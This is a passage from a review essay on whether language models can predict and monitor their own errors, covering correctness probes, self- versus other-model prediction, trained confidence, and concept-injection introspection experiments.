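| General trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On trivia, the text classifier was better for five of the six models. The activations mostly did better on new factual subjects, and neither method worked well on the maths problems. Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the activations contain information about the model's own abilities that the text lacks.

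The signal could still track familiarity. When Mistral 7B gave people's birth years, its highest-scoring right answers included those for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. One of its highest-scoring wrong answers was for A. A. Milne, the creator of Winnie-the-Pooh, whose birth year it gave as 1892 instead of 1882. The familiarity account predicts a high score for this answer because Milne is famous. The consistency account also predicts one if Mistral would always have said 1892, but the researchers didn't test this, since they took only one answer per question.

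Even a tiny outside model can sometimes predict a language model's errors well. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, used sBERT, an embedding model with 22.7 million parameters, to predict which questions Llama 3 8B would get right. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, sBERT's vectors gave an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.89 for a probe on Llama's own activations. Llama did much better in some domains than in others, so recognising the domain was often enough to predict whether it would be right. People use the same kind of cue. In an example from Koriat (1995), people who know little about South Africa decide that they won't know the answer to a question about it.

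When Seo and colleagues used different domains for training and testing, the figures fell to 0.58 for sBERT and 0.70 for Llama's activations. They attribute the remaining difference of 0.13 to the model's self-awareness. This probably overstates its self-awareness, because a larger outside model might learn more from the question than sBERT can.

Predicting success is harder when a model reasons at length before it answers. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 4,000 competition maths problems that students had also attempted. Using the model's activations from before it began to answer, the probes predicted how hard students found a problem (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) better than they predicted how often the model would solve it (0.40 to 0.64).

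Raising the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, from low to high reduced the signal's correlation with the model's success from 0.58 to 0.40. On other maths problems, the model solved 92.0% at high effort, up from 86.6% at low effort, but the AUROC of linear probes fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A nonlinear probe still reached 0.76 at high effort, so the activations held some information that the linear probes missed. Longer reasoning probably also makes success depend more on steps the model hasn't taken yet.

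The probes trained on GPT-OSS's own results predicted its failures better than the students' results did. The activations therefore contain more than a measure of what people find hard. But they might still reflect what is hard for most language models. Testing this would require a comparison with other models.

### Does a model predict its own errors best?

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Generalized Correctness Models*, using Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. They trained each model on records of its own right and wrong answers to MMLU questions, and separately on the other model's. One version of the predictor saw only the question, while another also saw the answer it had to judge. The table shows the AUROCs.

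| Predictor | Llama's success, question only | Qwen's success, question only | Llama's success, with answer | Qwen's success, with answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.747 | 0.732 | 0.788 | 0.784 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.753 | 0.763 | 0.875 | 0.838 |

Given only the question, Qwen predicted whether Llama would answer correctly about as well as Llama itself did. Xiao and colleagues highlight the accuracy of these predictions, 78.2% for Qwen and 77.6% for Llama. Those figures are uninformative because Llama got 78.3% of the questions right, so always predicting a correct answer would have done as well. By AUROC, a more useful measure here, Qwen predicted its own success slightly better than Llama predicted Qwen's, but averaged over both models, self-prediction scored only about 0.01 higher than prediction by the other model.

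Once the predictors could see the answer, Qwen was better at judging both models than Llama was. Qwen answers more MMLU questions correctly, so it can more often spot a wrong answer. Knowledge of the subject seems to matter more than access to the model being judged. Among five smaller models not trained for the task, Qwen3 8B was the best at judging each of the five. It predicted the correctness of Mistral 7B's answers with an AUROC of 0.844, against 0.633 for Mistral itself.

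These averages could hide a small advantage for a model's own activations. Ashuach and colleagues compared three models in pairs and point out that both models were right or both were wrong on about 80% of factual questions. An outside model's activations can therefore predict the target's success because they predict the outside model's own success. Across all questions, only Gemma's activations predicted its own success better than every outside model's did, and only by about 0.02.

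The researchers therefore also tested the same probes on only the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. Probes using a model's own activations did better than those using any other model's on all three factual sets. This advantage was near zero in the early layers and grew from about layer 10 to 15 onwards, which fits the idea that it comes from recalling facts. There was no advantage on maths problems.

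The factual advantage is small. When Ashuach and colleagues added the larger Qwen3 32B as a possible outside predictor, the three original models kept a lead of 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over layers, which was statistically significant in seven of nine cases. The reported gaps imply that even a model's own activations reached only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions, little better than chance. The way the questions were selected also puts the outside model at a disadvantage, because any sign that it would answer correctly itself now points to the wrong prediction. The results suggest that models have some information about their factual recall that other models lack, but they don't show that this information would help much on ordinary questions.

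Models may have a clearer advantage in predicting what they will do than in predicting whether they will be right. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which trained models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did with the same information. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) notes that this held only for simple tasks. A model could succeed by running much the same computation that produces the behaviour. The result would show which answer the model is going to give, and perhaps how firmly it favours that answer, but not whether the answer is true.

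### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, tested what models learn from being trained to predict their own accuracy. They used 10 open models, most of them with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and multiple-choice questions on general academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. The models answered without writing out any reasoning. A model's accuracy on a question was the probability it gave to the correct option. Its consistency was

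consistency = 1 − H / log M

where H is the entropy of its probabilities over the M options. If a model gives one of four options 97% and the others 1% each, its consistency is 0.88 whichever option is correct. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong. If it gives each option 25%, its consistency is zero and its accuracy is 0.25.

The researchers divided each question set by topic. In the medical set, for example, models were trained on 18 topics, such as surgery and psychiatry, and tested on ophthalmology, physiology and skin. Before training, the models' stated chances of answering a question correctly had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04 on average). The researchers then trained a small set of added weights and a linear readout from the last layer to predict the original model's accuracy from the question and its options. On the held-out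 topics, the correlation rose to 0.73. Part of the gain may come from reading confidence directly from the last layer instead of asking the model to state it, since no comparison separated the effect of this change from that of the training.

On most of the held-out topics, this trained confidence followed consistency more closely than accuracy, although the models had been trained only on accuracy. For Qwen3.5 9B on the medical topics, confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It was high for questions the model reliably got right, lower for questions it got right only some of the time, and high again for many questions it reliably got wrong. Confidence never fell below 25%, the rate for random guessing, even though the model's accuracy on many questions did.

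Arithmetic gave the opposite result. Qwen's trained confidence correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. But the held-out arithmetic topic was easy multiplication, which closely resembles the easy addition and harder multiplication in the training set. When the models trained on arithmetic were tested on academic or medical questions, their confidence also followed consistency. The further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence tended to match consistency rather than accuracy.

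The order of learning was similar. On the academic and medical sets, models began to track consistency early in training. They later learned to track their accuracy on the training questions almost perfectly, but this didn't carry over to the held-out topics. Yax and colleagues compare the model at this later stage to an outside observer who has learned which questions a model gets wrong. They regard consistency as something the model can read from its own internal state.

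To check that the last-layer readout wasn't just picking up the model's answer probabilities, the researchers repeated the training with a readout from the middle of the network. The average correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55, but the preference for consistency on academic and medical questions stayed about the same. On arithmetic, the preference for accuracy almost vanished.

This rules out a simple leak from the output, but it doesn't show that the readout directly measures the model's own consistency. Harder questions usually make any model less consistent, so a network that had learned to recognise hard questions could produce much the same pattern. Training one model to predict another's consistency would test this, and the results on self-prediction give some reason to expect the predicting model to do fairly well.

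### Errors that a model makes every time

A signal that follows consistency can be well calibrated and still miss a model's most persistent errors. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each. It always gets 70 of them right, always gives the same wrong answer to 10, and guesses at random on the other 20, getting 5 right. A confidence signal that depends only on consistency can do no better than assign 87.5% to all 80 consistent answers, since 70 of them are right, and 25% to the guesses.

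The calibration error is then zero and the AUROC is about 0.77. If the model abstains on the low-scoring questions, it avoids 15 of its 25 errors, and its accuracy on the questions it still answers rises from 75% to 87.5%. No higher threshold can improve on this, because the other 10 errors have the same score as the 70 remaining right answers.

Yax and colleagues suggest that such errors may be undetectable from the model's internal state. A model learns from text that contains false statements, so it may assign as much confidence to a false statement as to a true one. This seems most plausible for popular misconceptions. Other errors may arise when a model fails to use something it has represented correctly, and some of those seem to be detectable from its internal state.

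In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), simple probes recovered the correct result of a calculation with over 90% accuracy, and could do so even when the model's answer was wrong. The probes may have done some of the arithmetic themselves, but according to the paper, they more likely refined partial information about the result that the model had not fully used.

A signal that appears after the answer may carry information that an earlier signal lacked. Kumaran and colleagues trained one probe to predict which of its own errors Gemma 3 27B would reject, and another to predict whether it knew the answer. The two probes' directions were almost exactly at right angles (a cosine of 0.007), which suggests that the later signal doesn't simply repeat an earlier estimate of knowledge. However, Gemma still accepted most of its wrong answers, and those may include most of the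 errors it would make every time it was asked the same question.

The searches for H-Neurons came closer to isolating persistent errors, because they compared questions that a model always got right with questions that it always got wrong. But a model can give ten different wrong answers to the same question, and a measure of consistency would detect that error. To separate knowledge from consistency, researchers would need to match questions to which a model always gives the same wrong answer with equally familiar questions that it always answers correctly. A signal that distinguished these two groups on new topics could not be tracking familiarity or consistency alone.

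## Does any of this amount to self-monitoring?

The researchers who found these mechanisms differ over how much self-knowledge they imply. Ferrando and colleagues wrote in their preprint that models "might have self-knowledge", meaning internal representations of their own capabilities. In the conference version, they say more firmly that models can have it, though they note that this kind of awareness may be specific to recalling facts.

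The researchers who traced the "can't answer" circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku thought it could support a simple form of metacognition, but they couldn't tell whether it reflects a deeper awareness of what the model knows or only a plausible guess based on the name in the question. Kumaran and colleagues argue in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* that Gemma evaluates its answers in a second-order way, but they leave open whether this is introspection in a stronger sense.

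Singh and colleagues are the most sceptical, concluding that current evidence is not enough to show that language models monitor their own states. They did not test the mechanisms behind confidence, but they set out two conditions for introspection that apply to those mechanisms too.

### Privileged access and second-order computation

Privileged access means that a report depends on internal states that an observer could not work out from the input alone. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you feel yourself but other people have to infer from your expression or what you tell them.

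A model's report can be correct without meeting this condition. In an experiment by Comsa and Shanahan, a model wrote a sentence and then correctly identified its own sampling temperature. This didn't require introspection. A different model did just as well when it saw the same prompt and sentence, because the text itself revealed the temperature.

Someone who has a model's input and a copy of its weights can rerun the whole computation, so nothing inside the model is hidden from them. Whether the model has privileged access to its own states therefore depends on which observer it is compared with. For access to count as privileged, Song and colleagues, whose work Singh and colleagues build on, require a model's report to be more reliable than any a third party could produce with the same or less computation.

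The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. Trained models have predicted their own behaviour better than other models could. But when models judged whether sentences were grammatical, their judgements matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

Second-order computation is a stricter condition. It requires the report to come from a representation about another of the model's representations, such as one meaning "my answer was a guess". Depending on internal states isn't enough, because every computation in a language model does that. For example, a model that judges the sentiment of a text reads it from its internal states, but this isn't usually called introspection.

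Singh and colleagues illustrate the gap between the two conditions with a simple rule that reports tampering whenever the activations grow too large. Suppose that a model's internal vector normally has a length of 90 to 110, that tampering raises the length to 150, and that the rule reports tampering above 130. Its reports would always be correct, and they would depend on something absent from the text, so the rule has privileged access. But the rule only measures length and triggers a report, and nothing in it represents the vector as a state of the model.

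Both this rule and a real monitor could produce a high score. Singh and colleagues suggest looking at cases where the two should behave differently, such as a long vector without tampering, or tampering that leaves the length at 100. They would also expect a real monitor to respond to other relevant kinds of abnormality. Later parts of the model should then use the monitor's output as information about the model's own processing, for example to hedge an answer.

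### Predicting labels from a model's own activations

Some of the experiments that Singh and colleagues re-examined don't even meet the condition of privileged access. In one, Ji-An and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B short descriptions of everyday actions, some of them unethical. They scored the model's activations along a chosen direction and split the descriptions into two groups by score. They then showed the model descriptions labelled by group and asked it to label new ones. They took its success as a sign that it could monitor its activations.

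One of these directions came from a probe trained to detect unethical actions, so the model could have succeeded by judging the ethics of each action. Singh and colleagues then trained a probe on shuffled ethical labels, which still produced a direction in the model's activations, but one with no connection to ethics. The model's accuracy fell close to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

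Another direction was the one along which the activations varied most. For this direction, Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the tokens' starting vectors, before any layer had processed them, and it matched or beat the model. The labels were therefore predictable from the input, so success didn't require access to anything inside the model.

These results undermine the original evidence, but they don't show that models lack access to their states. A direction fitted to random labels probably plays no part in the model's computation, so there is little reason to expect the model to be able to read it.

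The other study is more closely related to confidence. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) claim that models can monitor and report their own belief states. They gave Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B questions that came with false information, such as a made-up encyclopedia statement that the capital of France is New York. "Paris" and "New York" then compete as the model reasons towards an answer.

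To measure how dominant each candidate was, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues took the model's internal vectors at every layer and token of its reasoning. They inserted each vector into a separate prompt that asked the model to describe what the vector stood for. The dominance of "Paris" is the share of vectors that led the model to mention Paris, which they describe as a measure of "internal confidence". They sorted the scores into three levels, showed the model 30 labelled examples, and asked it to predict the level for new ones.

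Singh and colleagues tried to predict the same levels using classifiers that were given only the starting vectors of two names from the prompt, such as "France" and "Rome". On a test set where guessing would give 33%, the models were right 39% to 47% of the time and the classifiers 48% to 54%. The researchers suspect that the classifiers picked up simple properties of the names, such as how common they are.

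The comparison isn't entirely even, because the classifiers learned from 450 examples and the models from 30. This matters for judging which is better at the task, but it doesn't support the claim of privileged access, because the classifiers show that the names alone are enough to do at least as well.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also offer causal evidence. When they injected a vector for the false answer, the model predicted higher dominance for that answer and lower dominance for the true one. Singh and colleagues reply that a model estimating dominance from the names would do the same, because the injection changes its information about the names.

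None of the criticised researchers seems to have published a reply, but Steinmetz Yalon and Geva shared their data with Singh and colleagues and helped them refine their claims. Jack Lindsey, whose experiment Singh and colleagues also criticised, gave them feedback.

### Injected thoughts

In 2025, Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, ran an experiment whose design meets the condition of privileged access. Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their activations, then sometimes added a vector for a concept such as bread. The text was the same either way, so the models could not infer the injection from it. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time, and they almost never reported an injection when there was none.

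Singh and colleagues object that the experiment included only normal and injected trials. "Someone has changed my activations" and "something is unusual" were true on the same trials, so the model might have detected only that something was unusual. They added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept, but left its activations alone. They used five open models because they had no access to Claude's internals.

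Gemma 3 27B never reported an injection on normal trials. It reported one on 10.9% of trials with a real injection and on 48.5% of trials with a manipulated prompt. These results are weaker evidence against self-monitoring than they seem, because the model could answer only "injection" or "no injection", and a prompt saying that it can't stop thinking about sushi is arguably a way of injecting a thought.

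The fairer test gave models a third option, to report that someone had manipulated the prompt. The table shows Llama 3.1 70B's responses with one version of the instructions.

| What the researchers did | Model reported nothing | Model reported an injection | Model reported a manipulated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

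An injection made both kinds of report more common, which fits the idea of a general alarm. But the model did distinguish between the sources to some extent. When it reported interference, it attributed it to an injection in 52% of trials with a real injection and 38% of trials with a manipulated prompt, a difference too small to rely on. Detection varied greatly between concepts, and Singh and colleagues reported the layer and strength at which injection worked best. With another version of the instructions, the model performed close to chance.

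A model could fail this test and still have a monitor. As Singh and colleagues point out, the monitor might register that a state is abnormal without identifying the source. A model could also pass without one, by learning what injected vectors usually look like. The test shows that these models don't specifically detect interventions, but it can't establish or rule out second-order computation.

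### Looking for a separate monitoring mechanism

The mechanism might settle the question if behaviour can't. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B detects injected concepts. Lindsey is a co-author, but the paper predates the criticism. With the settings the paper used most, Gemma reported an injection in about 39% of the trials that had one and in none of the trials that didn't.

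Macar and colleagues found a set of "gate" features in the later layers that promote the answer "No" and are usually most active when there is no injection. An injected vector activates features in earlier layers, which they call evidence carriers. Hundreds of thousands of these carriers, each weakly sensitive to certain directions, together suppress the gates. When the researchers reset the gates to their normal activations during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

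In this circuit, as in the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a negative response is the default and other features have to switch it off. Both circuits also seem to depend on training after the initial stage of text prediction. The base version of Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. OLMo 3.1 32B could distinguish the two cases only after training on pairs of better and worse responses.

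Macar and colleagues also show that the circuit is more than a tendency to say "yes". Suppressing the features that most promote "Yes" had no real effect. They then tested pairs of readily detected concepts, adding the difference between the two concepts in one case and subtracting it in the other. For 23% of the pairs, the model reported an injection in both cases, which a single "yes" direction couldn't produce.

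A largely separate mechanism in later layers names the injected concept, so detection is at least partly distinct from ordinary processing of the concept. Singh and colleagues cite the study as a first step towards the evidence they want. But many small detectors that together turn off a default answer could also be an elaborate version of the tampering rule. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to distinguish simulated from genuine introspection, or even to define the difference.

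Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, designed a task to answer several of these objections. They injected a concept at one of ten marked tokens, or nowhere, and asked the model which token they had changed. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters picked the right token 44% to 66% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing among the tokens. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest of the three, also reported a change in more than a third of the trials where nothing was injected.

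When the vectors were random but of the same length, accuracy was below chance. The models therefore weren't just finding the longest vector, which rules out the simplest version of the tampering rule on this task. They could still be using a rule that responds to meaningful directions and ignores random ones. Zou and colleagues also kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best, so the models may be less accurate on other concepts.

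They found that one group of attention heads affects whether the model reports any change, and another helps to select the token. Resetting the first group could suppress the report even when the second still carried the location. Zou and colleagues consider detecting an internal change introspective if the report depends on that change and isn't a direct translation of it into an answer. They therefore don't accept that anomaly detection is an alternative to introspection, and their disagreement with Singh and colleagues is partly about the definition.

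In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) found no ability in models to report changes to their own internals. Ferrara altered internal vectors, attention heads and sparse-autoencoder features in eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters, then asked them whether anything had changed. Their reports separated real changes from sham ones no better than chance (AUROC about 0.5007). A model fine-tuned for this task was almost perfect, so the method could have detected the ability. Linear probes detected the changes with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another, so the information was present.

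Model size alone can't explain the conflict, because Zou and colleagues got positive results with small models. However, they chose the concepts, layer and strength that worked best. Some small models can apparently report certain injected concepts in favourable conditions, but not changes to their own computation in general.

Ferrara found that Qwen 2.5 7B always gave the same yes-or-no answer but was less confident in it when its activations had really changed, with an AUROC of 0.647. As with stated confidence scores, a graded signal carried information that the words did not. This needn't involve monitoring, because disturbing a computation could make its output less certain even if nothing in the model represents the disturbance.

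Detecting an injected concept is also very different from knowing whether one can answer a question. Macar and colleagues note that their mechanism may not extend to other kinds of introspection. They did find a possible connection with confidence. The direction that best separated detected concepts from undetected ones promoted words such as "facts" and "knowledge" and suppressed words such as "confused" and "ambiguous". A simple follow-up would be to check whether the gates behave differently on trivia questions that Gemma gets wrong.

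### Entropy neurons, familiar names and "can't answer"

Entropy neurons are the weakest candidates for self-monitoring. The closest thing they produce to a report is a change in the certainty of the next-token prediction. The best-studied one responds to repeated text, which any observer can see. It affects certainty by increasing the norm of the residual stream before LayerNorm rescales it.

Singh and colleagues compare such cases to the metal strip in a thermostat. The strip bends as the temperature changes, but saying that it represents the temperature adds little to a description of how it works. Similarly, "this neuron makes the output less certain when text repeats" seems to describe the neuron's role completely. Nothing found so far suggests that these neurons evaluate confidence as well as regulate it.

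The latents for known and unknown names are better candidates for privileged access, but it is unclear how much better. Which names Gemma 2 recognises depends on its training, but famous names are widely known, so another model could probably guess most of them. Ashuach and colleagues found that a model's own activations have only a small advantage in predicting which facts it will recall. Nobody seems to have measured how well another model's activations predict when these latents fire.

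These latents also don't clearly meet the condition of second-order computation. A latent that fires on "Michael Jordan" might represent something about the model (that it can recall facts about him) or something about the world (that his name is well known). The unknown-entity latent does change Gemma's answer when it is asked whether it knows someone, but information about how well known the name is could have the same effect.

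The "can't answer" features in Claude look more like self-description, partly because of their name, which researchers chose after looking at the text on which the features fire. In the circuit itself, features for familiar names inhibit a default response. This is a direct causal path, and Singh and colleagues think self-monitoring would have to go beyond such paths.

The error about Andrej Karpathy is a rare case in which the name was familiar but Claude apparently couldn't answer the question. If the circuit had monitored what Claude could retrieve, it should have left "can't answer" on, but it responded to the familiar name instead. A single error is weak evidence, but it supports the idea that the circuit uses the name to predict whether Claude can answer.

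### Would the signal be the same for someone else's answer?

The signal that Gemma 3 27B stores just after an answer is the best candidate for self-monitoring. It influences the model's stated confidence, contains information beyond the probability of the answer's tokens, and can help the model reject its own errors.

Kumaran and colleagues regard this signal as a second-order evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, but "second-order" has two meanings. Fleming and Daw, whose models they draw on, use it to mean that confidence comes from a signal partly separate from the one that produced the answer. Singh and colleagues use it to mean that one representation is about another. A teacher marking a pupil's exam roughly fits the first meaning, because the teacher's judgement doesn't come from the process that produced the answers. But the teacher is monitoring the pupil's work, not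 their own mind. Gemma might likewise be evaluating its own answer without monitoring itself.

There is an argument for this reading, but no decisive experiment yet. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, Gemma read its answer in a new prompt, so the vector after the answer depended only on the model's weights and the text up to that point. The vector would have been identical if someone else had typed the same answer into the same prompt. The signal therefore can't contain a private record of how Gemma produced the answer. At most, it contains what Gemma can work out again by reading the text.

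Gemma's confidence rating doesn't seem to depend on comparing the answer with the one Gemma itself would give, at least for the answer's first word. Such a comparison would provide information about Gemma itself, and it is possible in principle. Gemma computes its own prediction of the next word at the colon before the answer, and later positions could compare that prediction with the actual answer. But changing the vector at the colon had no effect on the rating.

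Experiments with other models' answers also suggest that the signal is a general judgement. When Gemma received wrong answers written by GPT-4o, the signal after the answer still helped to predict whether Gemma could correct them. Xiao and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 72B judged Llama 3 70B's answers better than Llama did. If models had useful private information about how they reached their answers, Llama should have had an advantage, though Qwen's better knowledge of the subjects could have outweighed it.

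In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) studied cases where models misjudged an answer. In four models with up to 14 billion parameters, directions meant to separate right from wrong answers often ranked wrong answers the model endorsed above right answers it rejected. Signals like these seem to follow the model's opinion of an answer more than the answer's correctness. But a model can have an opinion about an answer without monitoring itself, just as any reader can.

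Some evidence suggests that models treat their own answers differently. Kumaran and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which choosing an answer made a model more confident in it, a bias also found in people. The model's confidence then depends partly on whose answer it is, but this makes the estimate worse. The bias could also arise simply because the model can read in the text which answer it chose.

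The missing experiment would give Gemma its own answers and other models' answers, matched for correctness and for the probability Gemma assigns them. It would also vary whether the prompt attributes each answer to Gemma or to someone else. If researchers could swap the stored signals between Gemma's answers and the other models' answers without changing the ratings, the signal would be a general judgement of answers. If the signal predicted errors better for Gemma's own answers, regardless of the attribution in the prompt, the case for self-monitoring would be much stronger.

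### When inference is enough

All of this assumes a demanding idea of introspection. Some philosophers hold that a mind knows its own states by representing them directly, through something like an inner sense or through thoughts about its other thoughts. Singh and colleagues criticise claims of introspection in this sense. They don't say that the researchers they criticise hold this view, and they accept that other accounts of introspection are easier to satisfy.

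The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that people learn about their own states by inference, using the same processes they use to understand others. The Claude researchers couldn't decide between deeper awareness and a plausible guess, but if Carruthers is right, the two may not be mutually exclusive. People also make a plausible guess about themselves when they decide that they probably know the capital of France because the country is so familiar. When such guesses are reliable, Carruthers could count them as self-knowledge.

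The philosopher Alex Byrne proposes that people find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true. To decide whether you believe that it is raining, you look out of the window rather than examine your own mind. On this account, Gemma would discover whether it believes an answer by judging whether the answer is right, so it doesn't matter that it might evaluate a stranger's answer in the same way.

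These accounts need a minimum standard, because otherwise a thermostat would also have self-knowledge. A reasonable standard is that the signal must be fairly reliable and must guide behaviour where the model's own knowledge matters. Entropy neurons don't meet it, because they adjust how certain the next-token prediction is without assessing what the model knows. The latents for familiar names guide refusals to some extent, but they are better at indicating whether a name is famous than whether the model knows a particular fact about it. Gemma's post-answer signal fits the standard best. It affects confidence ratings and can help detect errors, although the model still accepted about two thirds of its wrong answers.

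An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues shows how much a model can know about itself without evidence of self-monitoring. Singh and colleagues describe it as the best-controlled positive result of its kind. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to make choices for 100 imaginary people, each with randomly chosen preferences. The training examples showed the choices but not the preferences. When later asked how much each factor mattered, the model gave answers that had a correlation of 0.54 with the preferences that drove its choices. Models without this training couldn't guess them. But the training might have stored facts about the preferences, which the model then recalled like any other facts.

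The difference between monitoring and inference would matter most when a model's knowledge changes. If the proposed test erased facts about a famous person but left the name as familiar as before, a model that monitors its own recall should detect that the facts are missing, while one that infers what it knows from the name would stay just as confident and produce a false answer.
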